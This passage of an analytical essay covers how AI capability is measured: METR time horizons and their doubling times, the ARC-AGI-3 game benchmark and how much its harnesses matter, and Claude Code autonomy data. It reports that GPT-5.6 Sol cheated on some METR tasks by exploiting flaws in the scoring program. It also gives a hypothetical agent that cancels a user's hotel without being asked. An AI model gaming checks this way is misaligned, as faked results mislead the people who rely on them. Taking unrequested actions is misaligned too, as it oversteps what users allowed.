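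Each model then attempted each task about eight times in a harness that let it use tools. An attempt either passed or failed. Where a task had a finer score, the researchers turned it into a pass or fail by setting a threshold at human performance. They fitted a curve to each model's results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

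Here $t$ is the human time for the task, and $h$ and $\beta$ are numbers fitted to the model. When $t = h$, the formula gives 50%, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ controls how fast success falls on longer tasks. With natural logarithms, setting the probability to 80% gives

$$t_{80} = \frac{h}{4^{1/\beta}}$$

A model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.8 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 11 minutes, and 20% of the time on tasks of nearly six hours. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

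The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long the model works on it. A model with a one-hour horizon might take five minutes to finish a task that takes a person an hour.

OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3 (April 2025) had a horizon of 110 minutes. Across the leading models in between, the horizon doubled about every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate.

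### What improved between GPT-4 and o1

Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth to greater reliability, better recovery from mistakes, better logical reasoning and better tool use. Their evidence comes from reading transcripts of 31 failed attempts by the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, which they sorted by hand.

| Reason for failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
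| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Gave up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeated an action that had failed | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

The most striking change is in the fourth row, where GPT-4 often repeated a failed action and o1 rarely did. This fits Sinha and colleagues' finding that ordinary models tend to keep making mistakes after they have made several, while Qwen3 models with thinking turned on did not.

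The table can't show how much each ability contributed, because it counts only failures, and o1 failed on harder tasks. If GPT-4 failed 80 tasks out of 100 and o1 failed 50, the shares in the table would attribute 31 of GPT-4's failures and 3 of o1's to repeated actions, 15 and 11 to reasoning errors, and 10 and 9 to poor planning or tool choice. With these invented totals, nearly all the improvement would come from adapting to mistakes and hardly any from better plans. The samples are small, though, and only the difference in repeated actions is clearly too large to be chance.

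METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) similarly suggests that agents struggle more to carry out a sequence of actions than to perform single steps. So the time horizon seems to measure execution and adaptation at least as much as planning. Comparing o1 with GPT-4 also doesn't show that reasoning training caused the improvement, because the models differ in other ways too.

### From four minutes to at least sixteen hours

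METR has changed its measurements twice since then. In January 2026 it expanded its task set to 228 tasks, and in March it corrected its calculation, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Figures from before and after the correction should therefore not be combined in one series. The figures in the first column below use the larger task set but predate the correction.

| Model | Released | Before March 2026 | After the correction |
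|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | – | 40 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 14 h 30 min | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | – | at least 16 hours |

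Most of the later figures come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* by the journalist Lee (2026), which gives rounded values taken from METR's chart in April.

How fast the horizon has grown depends on where the trend line starts. METR published these doubling times in January, for models up to Claude Opus 4.5:

| Trend starts in | Original tasks | Enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
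| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The enlarged set's first row uses the original estimates for the models before GPT-4. The March correction matters little here, because a 20% cut removes only about a third of one doubling.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), found that the doubling times are fairly robust. METR treats its human times as exact, although some rest on few attempts or on guesses. Allowing for this uncertainty changed the doubling times by less than 10%. The horizons are much less certain. If the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than typical, by as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Counting people who failed the tasks would raise the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time could also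 be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to stronger engineers, but this question remains open.

### Whether reasoning models bent the curve

Reasoning models, which arrived in late 2024, seem to be the reason the doubling time halved. Kwa and colleagues had already noticed that o3 was above the long-run trend by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006).

But part of the effect comes from the choice of start date. The horizon barely moved for over a year. Both versions of GPT-4 from 2023 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from March 2024 had horizons of about 4 minutes, and GPT-4o reached only 5 or 6 minutes that May. A trend line that starts in 2024 leaves out most of this flat stretch but includes all of the rise that followed.

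When the flat stretch is included, growth speeds up much less, and there is hardly a break in the trend. On the original tasks, the horizon doubled about every 200 days from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and about every 170 days from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5.

The growth since o1 is better evidence of a change. The time horizon rose from 40 minutes for o1 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 14 months, doubling about every 100 days. The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from about 5 to 66 hours, but even 5 hours would imply a doubling time of under 150 days, well below the earlier seven months.

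Progress on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines scores from many tests into a single scale, has also sped up. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI reported that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, compared with about 8 before. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule, the index implies a doubling time of seven or eight months before April 2024 and four months after, which is close to what METR found.

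This agreement is less impressive than it seems, because the rule comes from models that METR had tested, and programming weighs heavily in both measures. The April 2024 date also fits poorly with the claim that reasoning models caused the change, since OpenAI didn't release its preview of o1 until five months later. But a date estimated from a few dozen models could easily be off by that much. Better pretraining might also have started the acceleration before reasoning training continued it.

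### A jump or a steeper trend

Between May and December 2024, the longest time horizon of any OpenAI model rose from 5 or 6 minutes to 40 minutes. This jump occurred between releases, so it isn't evidence that time horizon jumps as models are scaled up.

The jump's apparent size depends on how a task's length in human time relates to its difficulty for a model. In its formula, METR assumes that making a task ten times longer always adds the same amount of difficulty. The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship from the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. He found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for models, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising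 it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Most of the rise from GPT-4o to o1 falls in the easy range, so the true improvement was probably smaller than the chart shows. This doesn't apply to the later rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, because both models lie beyond the easy range. The horizon rose from 1 hour to over 5 hours in the nine months between them, doubling about every 113 days.

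*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and argues that no measure of AI ability has units of constant size, as degrees Celsius do for temperature, so no chart can show by itself that one model was a big leap and another a small step. This is right, and Fithian's result is an example. But we can still check whether a change in slope appears on several reasonable scales, and this one roughly does.

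The horizon kept growing at the faster rate for more than a year after o1. If learning to reason had been a single threshold, we would expect one jump and then a return to the old rate. The growth looks more like a steeper trend, with a jump at the start that the scale exaggerates. That would make sense if developers kept improving reasoning training after they first got it to work.

A second acceleration may have begun in late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) finds that Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could also fit a one-time jump at Mythos with otherwise unchanged progress, but Anthropic's unreleased models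 fit a steeper trend better.

### Other causes of the faster growth

Reasoning models weren't the only change after 2024, as developers also began to train models heavily on the kind of work METR tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning well. Epoch AI found no acceleration on a fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test in which models work without outside tools. It cautions that it could have missed a change because it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

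The most serious rival explanation is that practice on coding tasks lengthened the horizon, rather than better reasoning in general. In that case the gains should be largest on coding tasks, and so far they are. Better general reasoning should have sped up progress on unfamiliar work as well. The two explanations are hard to separate because the same reinforcement learning that teaches a model to fix bugs also teaches it to reason about them. A useful experiment would be to train two copies of one base model, one on mathematics alone and the other on agentic coding, and measure both horizons.

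The amount of compute may matter as much as what developers spend it on. The essay *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year and argues that this pace will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of the compute budget. While that share is small, developers can multiply the compute used for reinforcement learning many times over without raising the total much, but once it is large, further growth requires a bigger budget. On this account, reasoning training has sped up the growth of time horizons only temporarily.

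The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR attributed most of the later acceleration at Anthropic to the use of AI in research and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Outsiders can't check this very well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Harnesses seem to explain little. When METR moved its tests to a different software framework in January, it ran five models on the original tasks in both frameworks.

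| Model | Old framework | New framework |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

The differences go in both directions and are tiny compared with the fiftyfold rise since GPT-4. But both frameworks are general-purpose, so the comparison doesn't show how much a harness built for long projects might add.

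Changing the tasks had a larger effect. With the new set, the estimates for the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The models hadn't changed, but the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty. That accounts for some of the steepness but not the bend, which was already there with the original tasks.

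The doubling time also depends on the choice of human times. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs in real software, and got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own tasks. One possible reason is that the bug times are guesses of how long an engineer who already knows the code would take, and they may be too low for the easier bugs.

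### The half-life model

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation of why models fail more often on longer tasks. Suppose that a model has the same small chance of a fatal error in every minute of human working time. Its chance of success then falls by half with each additional stretch of length $h$, just as a radioactive substance decays:

$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/h}$$

This is the compounding rule with minutes in place of steps, and the half-life $h$ is the 50% time horizon. Solving for 80% gives

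$$t_{80} = h\,\log_2\frac{1}{0.8} \approx 0.32\,h$$

The model is appealing because it needs only an AI system's 50% horizon to predict how long a task the system can do with 80% or 99% reliability. However, the actual gap between the horizons is wider than the model predicts.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life model | any | – | 0.32 |
| GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 37 seconds | 0.18 |
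| Claude Opus 4.5, original tasks | 4 h 49 min | 27 minutes | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, before the correction | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 0.07 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | about 4 hours | at most 0.25 |

The half-life model, which assumes a constant risk of failure over time, predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, more than three times the actual estimate. It also underestimates success on long tasks. On a task four times as long as the 50% horizon, it predicts a 6% chance of success, while a logistic curve with a ratio of 0.09 between the 80% and 50% horizons gives about 31%.

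So the risk per minute can't be constant across METR's tasks. A risk that rises as the model works, as Sinha and colleagues found with running sums, wouldn't explain the ratio either. Success would stay high at first and then drop quickly, which would bring the two horizons closer together, but the measured horizons are further apart than a constant risk predicts.

A better explanation is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. For example, a model might have a half-life of 1 hour on half of the tasks and 20 hours on the other half. Its overall 50% horizon would be about 3 hours 15 minutes and its 80% horizon about 41 minutes, a ratio of 0.21, even though the risk of failure is constant over time within each group. The hard tasks lower its success rate on short work, and the easy ones raise it on long work. A larger difference between the groups would lower the ratio further.

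Models might also become less likely to fail as they go on, for example because most fatal mistakes happen during setup. Errors in the human times would flatten the curve too, since some tasks labelled as half an hour may really take much longer. METR gets both horizons from the same fitted curve, so the 80% figure depends partly on the shape of the formula. That figure is particularly uncertain for Claude Opus 4.5, because its 27 minutes falls in the range where Fithian found that task length hardly affects difficulty.

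If the mixture explanation is right, a longer horizon needn't mean fewer errors per step. The horizon also grows when a model learns to do kinds of tasks it used to fail at any length. The earlier calculations, in which a tiny gain in step accuracy doubles the length of task a model can finish, hold for a single kind of work, such as adding a list of numbers, so we can't apply them directly to METR's chart to infer an agent's error rate.

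The two horizons also describe different amounts of autonomy. A manager who can accept failure half the time could give Claude Opus 4.5 a job of nearly five hours, but one who needs four jobs in five to succeed could only give it jobs of less than half an hour. A comment on *METR Time Horizons* notes that the two horizons had historically moved together, which makes the recent gap surprising. Mythos may have narrowed the gap again, but we can't tell because its 50% figure is only a lower bound.

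### The ceiling of the test

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails. The enlarged set has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR timed people on five of them and estimated how long the rest would take. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR researcher Cotra (2026) calls the set nearly saturated and doesn't take the 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 literally.

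Near the ceiling, small differences in the results have large effects on the measured horizon. With a curve as flat as Claude Opus 4.5's, raising the success rate at a given length from 50% to 60% doubles the horizon. A few lucky or unlucky attempts on a handful of long tasks could shift the success rate that much. METR's chart page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, so it gives only a lower bound for Mythos.

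METR's June 2026 estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. The model cheated if it passed a task without doing the work, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. The estimate was 11 hours under the strictest scoring, over 270 hours under the most lenient, and 71 hours under scoring in between.

None of the three figures is simply correct. A model that cheats hasn't done the task, so counting the attempt as a success overstates what it can do. But it might have been able to do the task without cheating, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. For a user, the strict figure is more relevant, because an agent that fakes its results needs supervision however capable it is. Whether there was a jump in mid-2026 also depends on the scoring rule, since GPT-5.6 Sol would be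 slightly behind Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours and far ahead of every earlier model at 270.

In November 2026 METR published an update with harder tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks would take people far longer than the earlier ones, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. In the title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also warn that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

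### Tasks without a clear finish

METR's original tasks come with clear instructions and a program that checks the result. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer ones on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, especially when they had to seek out information or got no clear feedback. But they improved about as fast on the messier half of these tasks as on the less messy half, so messiness seems to shorten the horizon without slowing its growth.

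Familiarity with the work also greatly affects how long a task takes. On a small set of METR's own software issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Models performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict. A horizon of 5 hours in METR's units may therefore correspond to work that a maintainer finishes in 17 minutes to an hour. This probably explains part of the gap between METR's chart and work at AI labs, where Naam calculates 80% horizons of only about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI.

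The November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America links these poor results to the difficulty of applying reinforcement learning when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. The results favour the view that the horizon grew fast more because of training on checkable work than because of a general gain in reasoning. But they are weak evidence, because even a very good reasoner might lack the experience to know which tests a laboratory needs.

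## ARC-AGI-3: working out unknown rules and goals

METR gives models instructions, and most of its tasks involve software, which the models know well. ARC-AGI-3 removes both advantages. It is a collection of small video games without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. It tests adaptation more than the ability to carry out a plan. When ARC Prize released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. By November, several models scored over 97%.

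### From static puzzles to games

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as filling in every closed shape, and apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper in which ARC Prize presents the games, reports that base models still do badly on these puzzles. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 were the first systems built on language models to make real progress.

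ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. Its puzzles often combine several rules, and people need about five minutes for each instead of 30 seconds. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams in that year's competition scored 24%. Commercial models then overtook the competition entries, and in early 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%.

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. Anyone can play 25 of them, and ARC Prize keeps the other 110 for testing. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens until the player acts. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones.

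The designers left words, numbers and familiar symbols, such as pictures of keys, out of the games. They also checked that the games differed, and considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics.

### Learning one game

ARC Prize says the games require four abilities: exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. A public game called cd82, discussed in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, shows how they work together.

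The player starts by exploring, and finds that one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint. The player then models the game by turning these observations into a rule that the container's position determines which side gets the paint. The player must also guess the goal, which is to reproduce a pattern in the top-left corner of the screen. The player can plan which way to turn the container before each dip only after working out the rule and the goal. If the result doesn't match the pattern, the player has to decide whether the plan or the rule was wrong.

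By its fourth action, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had seen the container rotate, and by its sixth it had seen the paint. It never connected the two, and it scored zero on the game.

In the 160 replays that ARC Prize studied, the most common problem was that the models noticed what an action did but did not work out what it was for. They also mistook the games for ones they knew. For example, GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about key combinations, as the brick-breaking game Breakout.

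Sometimes a model won a level despite misunderstanding the rules. In the game ka59, the player controls two characters, one at a time. Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 actions while mistakenly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to match shapes and push things, but it kept clicking on the targets.

These mistakes differ from the failures to look ahead in tests like Sokoban, where the player knows the rules and the goal. Here the models mostly failed before they knew enough about the rules and goal to plan. The diagnosis has some weaknesses. Coding agents did the first reading of the replays, with people checking the findings. GPT-5.5's explanations came from separate runs because the standard test did not return its reasoning.

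### Scoring by the number of actions

A patient player could win some levels by trying everything, so ARC Prize measures action efficiency, which compares the player's number of actions with a human baseline. If the baseline for level $l$ is $h_l$ actions and the player takes $a_l$, the score for the level is

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

Squaring the ratio makes waste expensive. A player who takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one who takes three times as many gets 11%. An unfinished level scores zero. (The paper's text says that a level can earn at most 115%, although the square of 1.15 is 132%.)

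The score for a game with $n$ levels, of which the player completes the first $k$, is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

Later levels therefore count for more, and great efficiency on early levels can't make up for missing the later ones. Suppose a model clears three levels out of six:

| Level | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score | Weight |
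|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 9% | 3 |
| 4 to 6 | – | not completed | 0% | 15 in total |

The weighted sum is $1 + 0.5 + 0.27 = 1.77$, and the weights add up to 21, so the model scores 8.4%. If it had matched the baseline on all three levels, it would have scored 29%. The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them completed. This is what it means by saying that humans can solve 100% of the games. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it (the larger of the two middle counts if an even number did). In *momom2's Shortform*, the forum user momom2 objects that leaving out the people who failed guarantees a high human score. That is a fair criticism of the comparison with humans.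 In July 2026 OpenAI estimated that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games, so a model can score well below 100% and still play better than most people.

The scoring does not count reasoning between actions, so a model can write thousands of words before each move without losing points. This makes the low scores at launch more surprising than they would be in a test with a time limit.

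### Strong on static puzzles, weak on games

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. Initial reports gave slightly different figures. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* put Gemini first with 0.37%, under an earlier scoring method that used the second-best human as the baseline.

The gap between static puzzles and games lasted for months, as the scores in ARC Prize's *Results* show.

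| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September | 89.2% | 35.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 81.7% | 2.6% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, are about two points apart on the puzzles and 70 points apart on the games. GPT-5.6 beat both on the puzzles but did far worse than Sonnet on the games. Being good at finding the rule behind a set of examples is evidently not enough to work out a game. However, the list doesn't give the harness used for each result, which can make a large difference.

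Every model on the list that scored above 30% on the games also scored at least 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2. We would expect this if adaptation required strong reasoning plus something else. But newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, which could produce the same pattern.

ARC-AGI-2 scores may also overstate how well models reason. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers with a program, and train on the successful reasoning. ARC Prize believes something like this has happened, whether or not developers intended it. In one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green and 6 magenta, which are the colours ARC puzzles use, although the prompt had not mentioned colours or named the benchmark.

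ARC Prize explains the gap by arguing that models reason well only when the base model knows the field and training gave exact feedback on whether answers were correct. Mathematics and programming meet both conditions, while an unfamiliar game meets neither. This fits Men and colleagues' crafting worlds, where good reasoning couldn't replace missing recipes. In the games, players can discover the missing rules by experimenting, but they must also decide which experiments to try.

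Simple programs that explored by trial and error did surprisingly well. In a preview competition in the summer of 2025, an entry called StochasticGoose scored 12.58% on three hidden games. It used a small image-recognition network, trained with reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the screen. The runner-up built a map of the screens it had seen and scored 6.71%. Both explored as many actions as possible to find a winning sequence, without working out how the game worked. The games and conditions differed from those at launch, so these scores don't prove that such programs played better than Opus 4.6, but they do show that a score of around 10% doesn't require much reasoning.

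### From 0.5% to 62.7%

Scores rose quickly from June onwards. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 1.5% for Opus 4.8. In July GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, scored 7.8%, and two weeks later Opus 5 scored 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

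The scoring exaggerates how sudden this was. A player has to clear the levels in order, so small chances of failure compound, much as they do in a long plan. Suppose a model clears each level it reaches with probability $q$ and uses as many actions as the baseline. In a game with six levels, its expected score is

$$\frac{1}{21}\sum_{l=1}^{6} l\,q^l$$

Solving this for $q$ gives the chance per level that each score implies.

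| Model | Score | Implied chance of clearing a level |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 89% |

The odds of clearing a level roughly triple from each row to the next. These figures are only illustrative, because first levels are easier than later ones and models sometimes waste actions. The assumption about efficiency is still reasonable for recent models, because ARC Prize found that a model that understands a game usually plays it about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected these models to need many more actions than people, even when they won.

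ARC Prize calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change", but on the per-level scale, its improvement over Opus 5 is about the same size as the earlier ones. The overall rise was still remarkably fast, taking only about six months. After GPT-5.6 came out, the newsletter writer Alberto extended the trend in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* and expected models to max out the test by the end of the year, but they did so even sooner.

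These are jumps between releases. The two companies that made the five models haven't disclosed the models' sizes or training compute, so the scores can't show whether the ability jumps with scale. ARC Prize also changed its prompt when it tested Opus 4.8, inviting the model to pass notes to its next turn. It did not retest the six earlier models with the new prompt, to save about $40,000. Some of the first increase may therefore come from this change.

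### What the harness remembered

In July OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, played so badly. It found that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and kept only its past moves and brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A single screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, the conversation could hold at most about 42 screens. The sixth level of one public game takes people about 50 actions, so the harness could drop the start of the level before a model finished it.

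OpenAI changed two settings so that GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning and summarized the conversation when it became too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output. OpenAI concluded that the low score reflected the test conditions as well as the model. ARC Prize replied that it avoids company-specific settings so that it can compare models fairly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

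ARC Prize then tested Astra with two harnesses and published both sets of scores on the same day. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model provider's own methods for keeping reasoning and summarising long conversations.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
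| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the test conditions, but not the model's parameters, raised Astra's best score from 62.7% to 99.9%. More reasoning helps a great deal in the Standard harness and hardly at all in the other harness, probably because a model that forgets its conclusions has to reach them again on every turn.

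TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beats Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. In the last two rows of the Standard column, turning reasoning off doubled the score compared with low effort, probably because the model then does its thinking in its visible reply, which the harness carries forward. If so, "none" turns off only private reasoning and the model may still reason in its notes, so the 34-point gap is weak evidence that the games need memory but very little reasoning.

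Losing its earlier reasoning doesn't always hurt a model. In Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task, the latest total contained everything the model needed, and deleting old turns helped. In an unfamiliar game, however, the model has to remember its theory of the rules and the evidence for it.

It isn't obvious which harness is fairer. ARC Prize argues that a generally intelligent system should be able to decide what to write down, and choosing what to remember is arguably part of adaptation. But the human testers did not forget their thoughts after every move, so the adapter seems closer to the conditions they had and better for judging whether a model can work out a game at all. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies.

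The adapter contains no advice about the games, unlike harnesses that people build for particular games, such as one from Duke University that lets a model run code to search its past actions. With the Duke harness, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. ARC Prize takes this as evidence that hand-built strategies don't carry over to new games. Two games are a small sample, but the first result shows that Opus 4.6 could read the screen and control a game well enough to win.

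### Better reasoning or more practice

Memory can't explain the whole rise, because Astra, the newer model, scored much higher than GPT-5.6 Sol both with and without retained private reasoning. In the Standard harness, which didn't let either model keep its reasoning, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. With retained reasoning and summaries, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, and Astra scored 99.9% on the private games, which are harder.

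Better reasoning is one possible cause. Astra wrote notes in a compact code of its own, recording the rules of the game, the next few steps of its plan and details such as that on turn 5 its character was at position (24,20), carried nothing and faced west. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 had already turned games into algebra and written equations for reflections. ARC Prize credits Opus 5's score to stronger logical reasoning. In the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, which it couldn't have done by trying everything.

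But developers may also have trained their models on similar games. ARC Prize's policy is to discount systems prepared specially for the test, yet it can't inspect a commercial model's training data. The private games have different mechanics from the 25 public ones, so a model can't have memorised their solutions. However, all the games share a screen size, a set of controls and a style of level design. A model trained on thousands of imitations of these games might learn to test every key first, look for a pattern to copy, and expect each level to introduce a new rule. Those habits would help with any ARC-AGI-3 game but perhaps not with unfamiliar office software.

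This possibility makes it harder to test ARC Prize's theory that reasoning depends on knowledge and feedback. If developers didn't train on such games, the theory looks wrong, or at least out of date, because the models learned to handle unfamiliar rules without that practice. If they did, the theory could still be right, since a game that reports every completed level provides the kind of feedback reinforcement learning needs. OpenAI's best evidence against narrow practice as the explanation is that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel, so the model could have known many of its rules.

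In November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, without stating which harness each had used. The test no longer distinguishes the best models from one another. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is generally intelligent, and it notes that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals. An agent in a real workplace also has to deal with changing rules and people who disagree about the goal.

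## How much human help AI agents need in real research and engineering

An agent that gets stuck on real work can usually ask someone for help, which ARC-AGI-3 and most other tests don't allow. AI companies have begun to publish figures on how often people direct and correct their agents. These figures are a rough guide to how much help the agents need, although people sometimes step in when they don't have to.

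An agent may be able to do more without help than its users should trust it to do. Suppose the traveller's agent always finds the cheapest flight that lands before noon, but on one trip in fifty it also cancels her hotel to save money, without being asked. She shouldn't let it use her credit card unsupervised. Better reasoning might help it find flights without making it less likely to cancel the hotel.

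### How long people let Claude Code work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The researchers measured the length of each turn, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. To study the most ambitious uses, they looked at the longest turns. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

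Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 during that period, but the curve rose smoothly. The researchers argue that if autonomy depended only on the model's ability, turns would have lengthened abruptly with each new model. They suggest that experienced users came to trust the tool and gave it harder work, and that the product itself improved. They conclude that models can already work more independently than people let them, a gap they call a deployment overhang.

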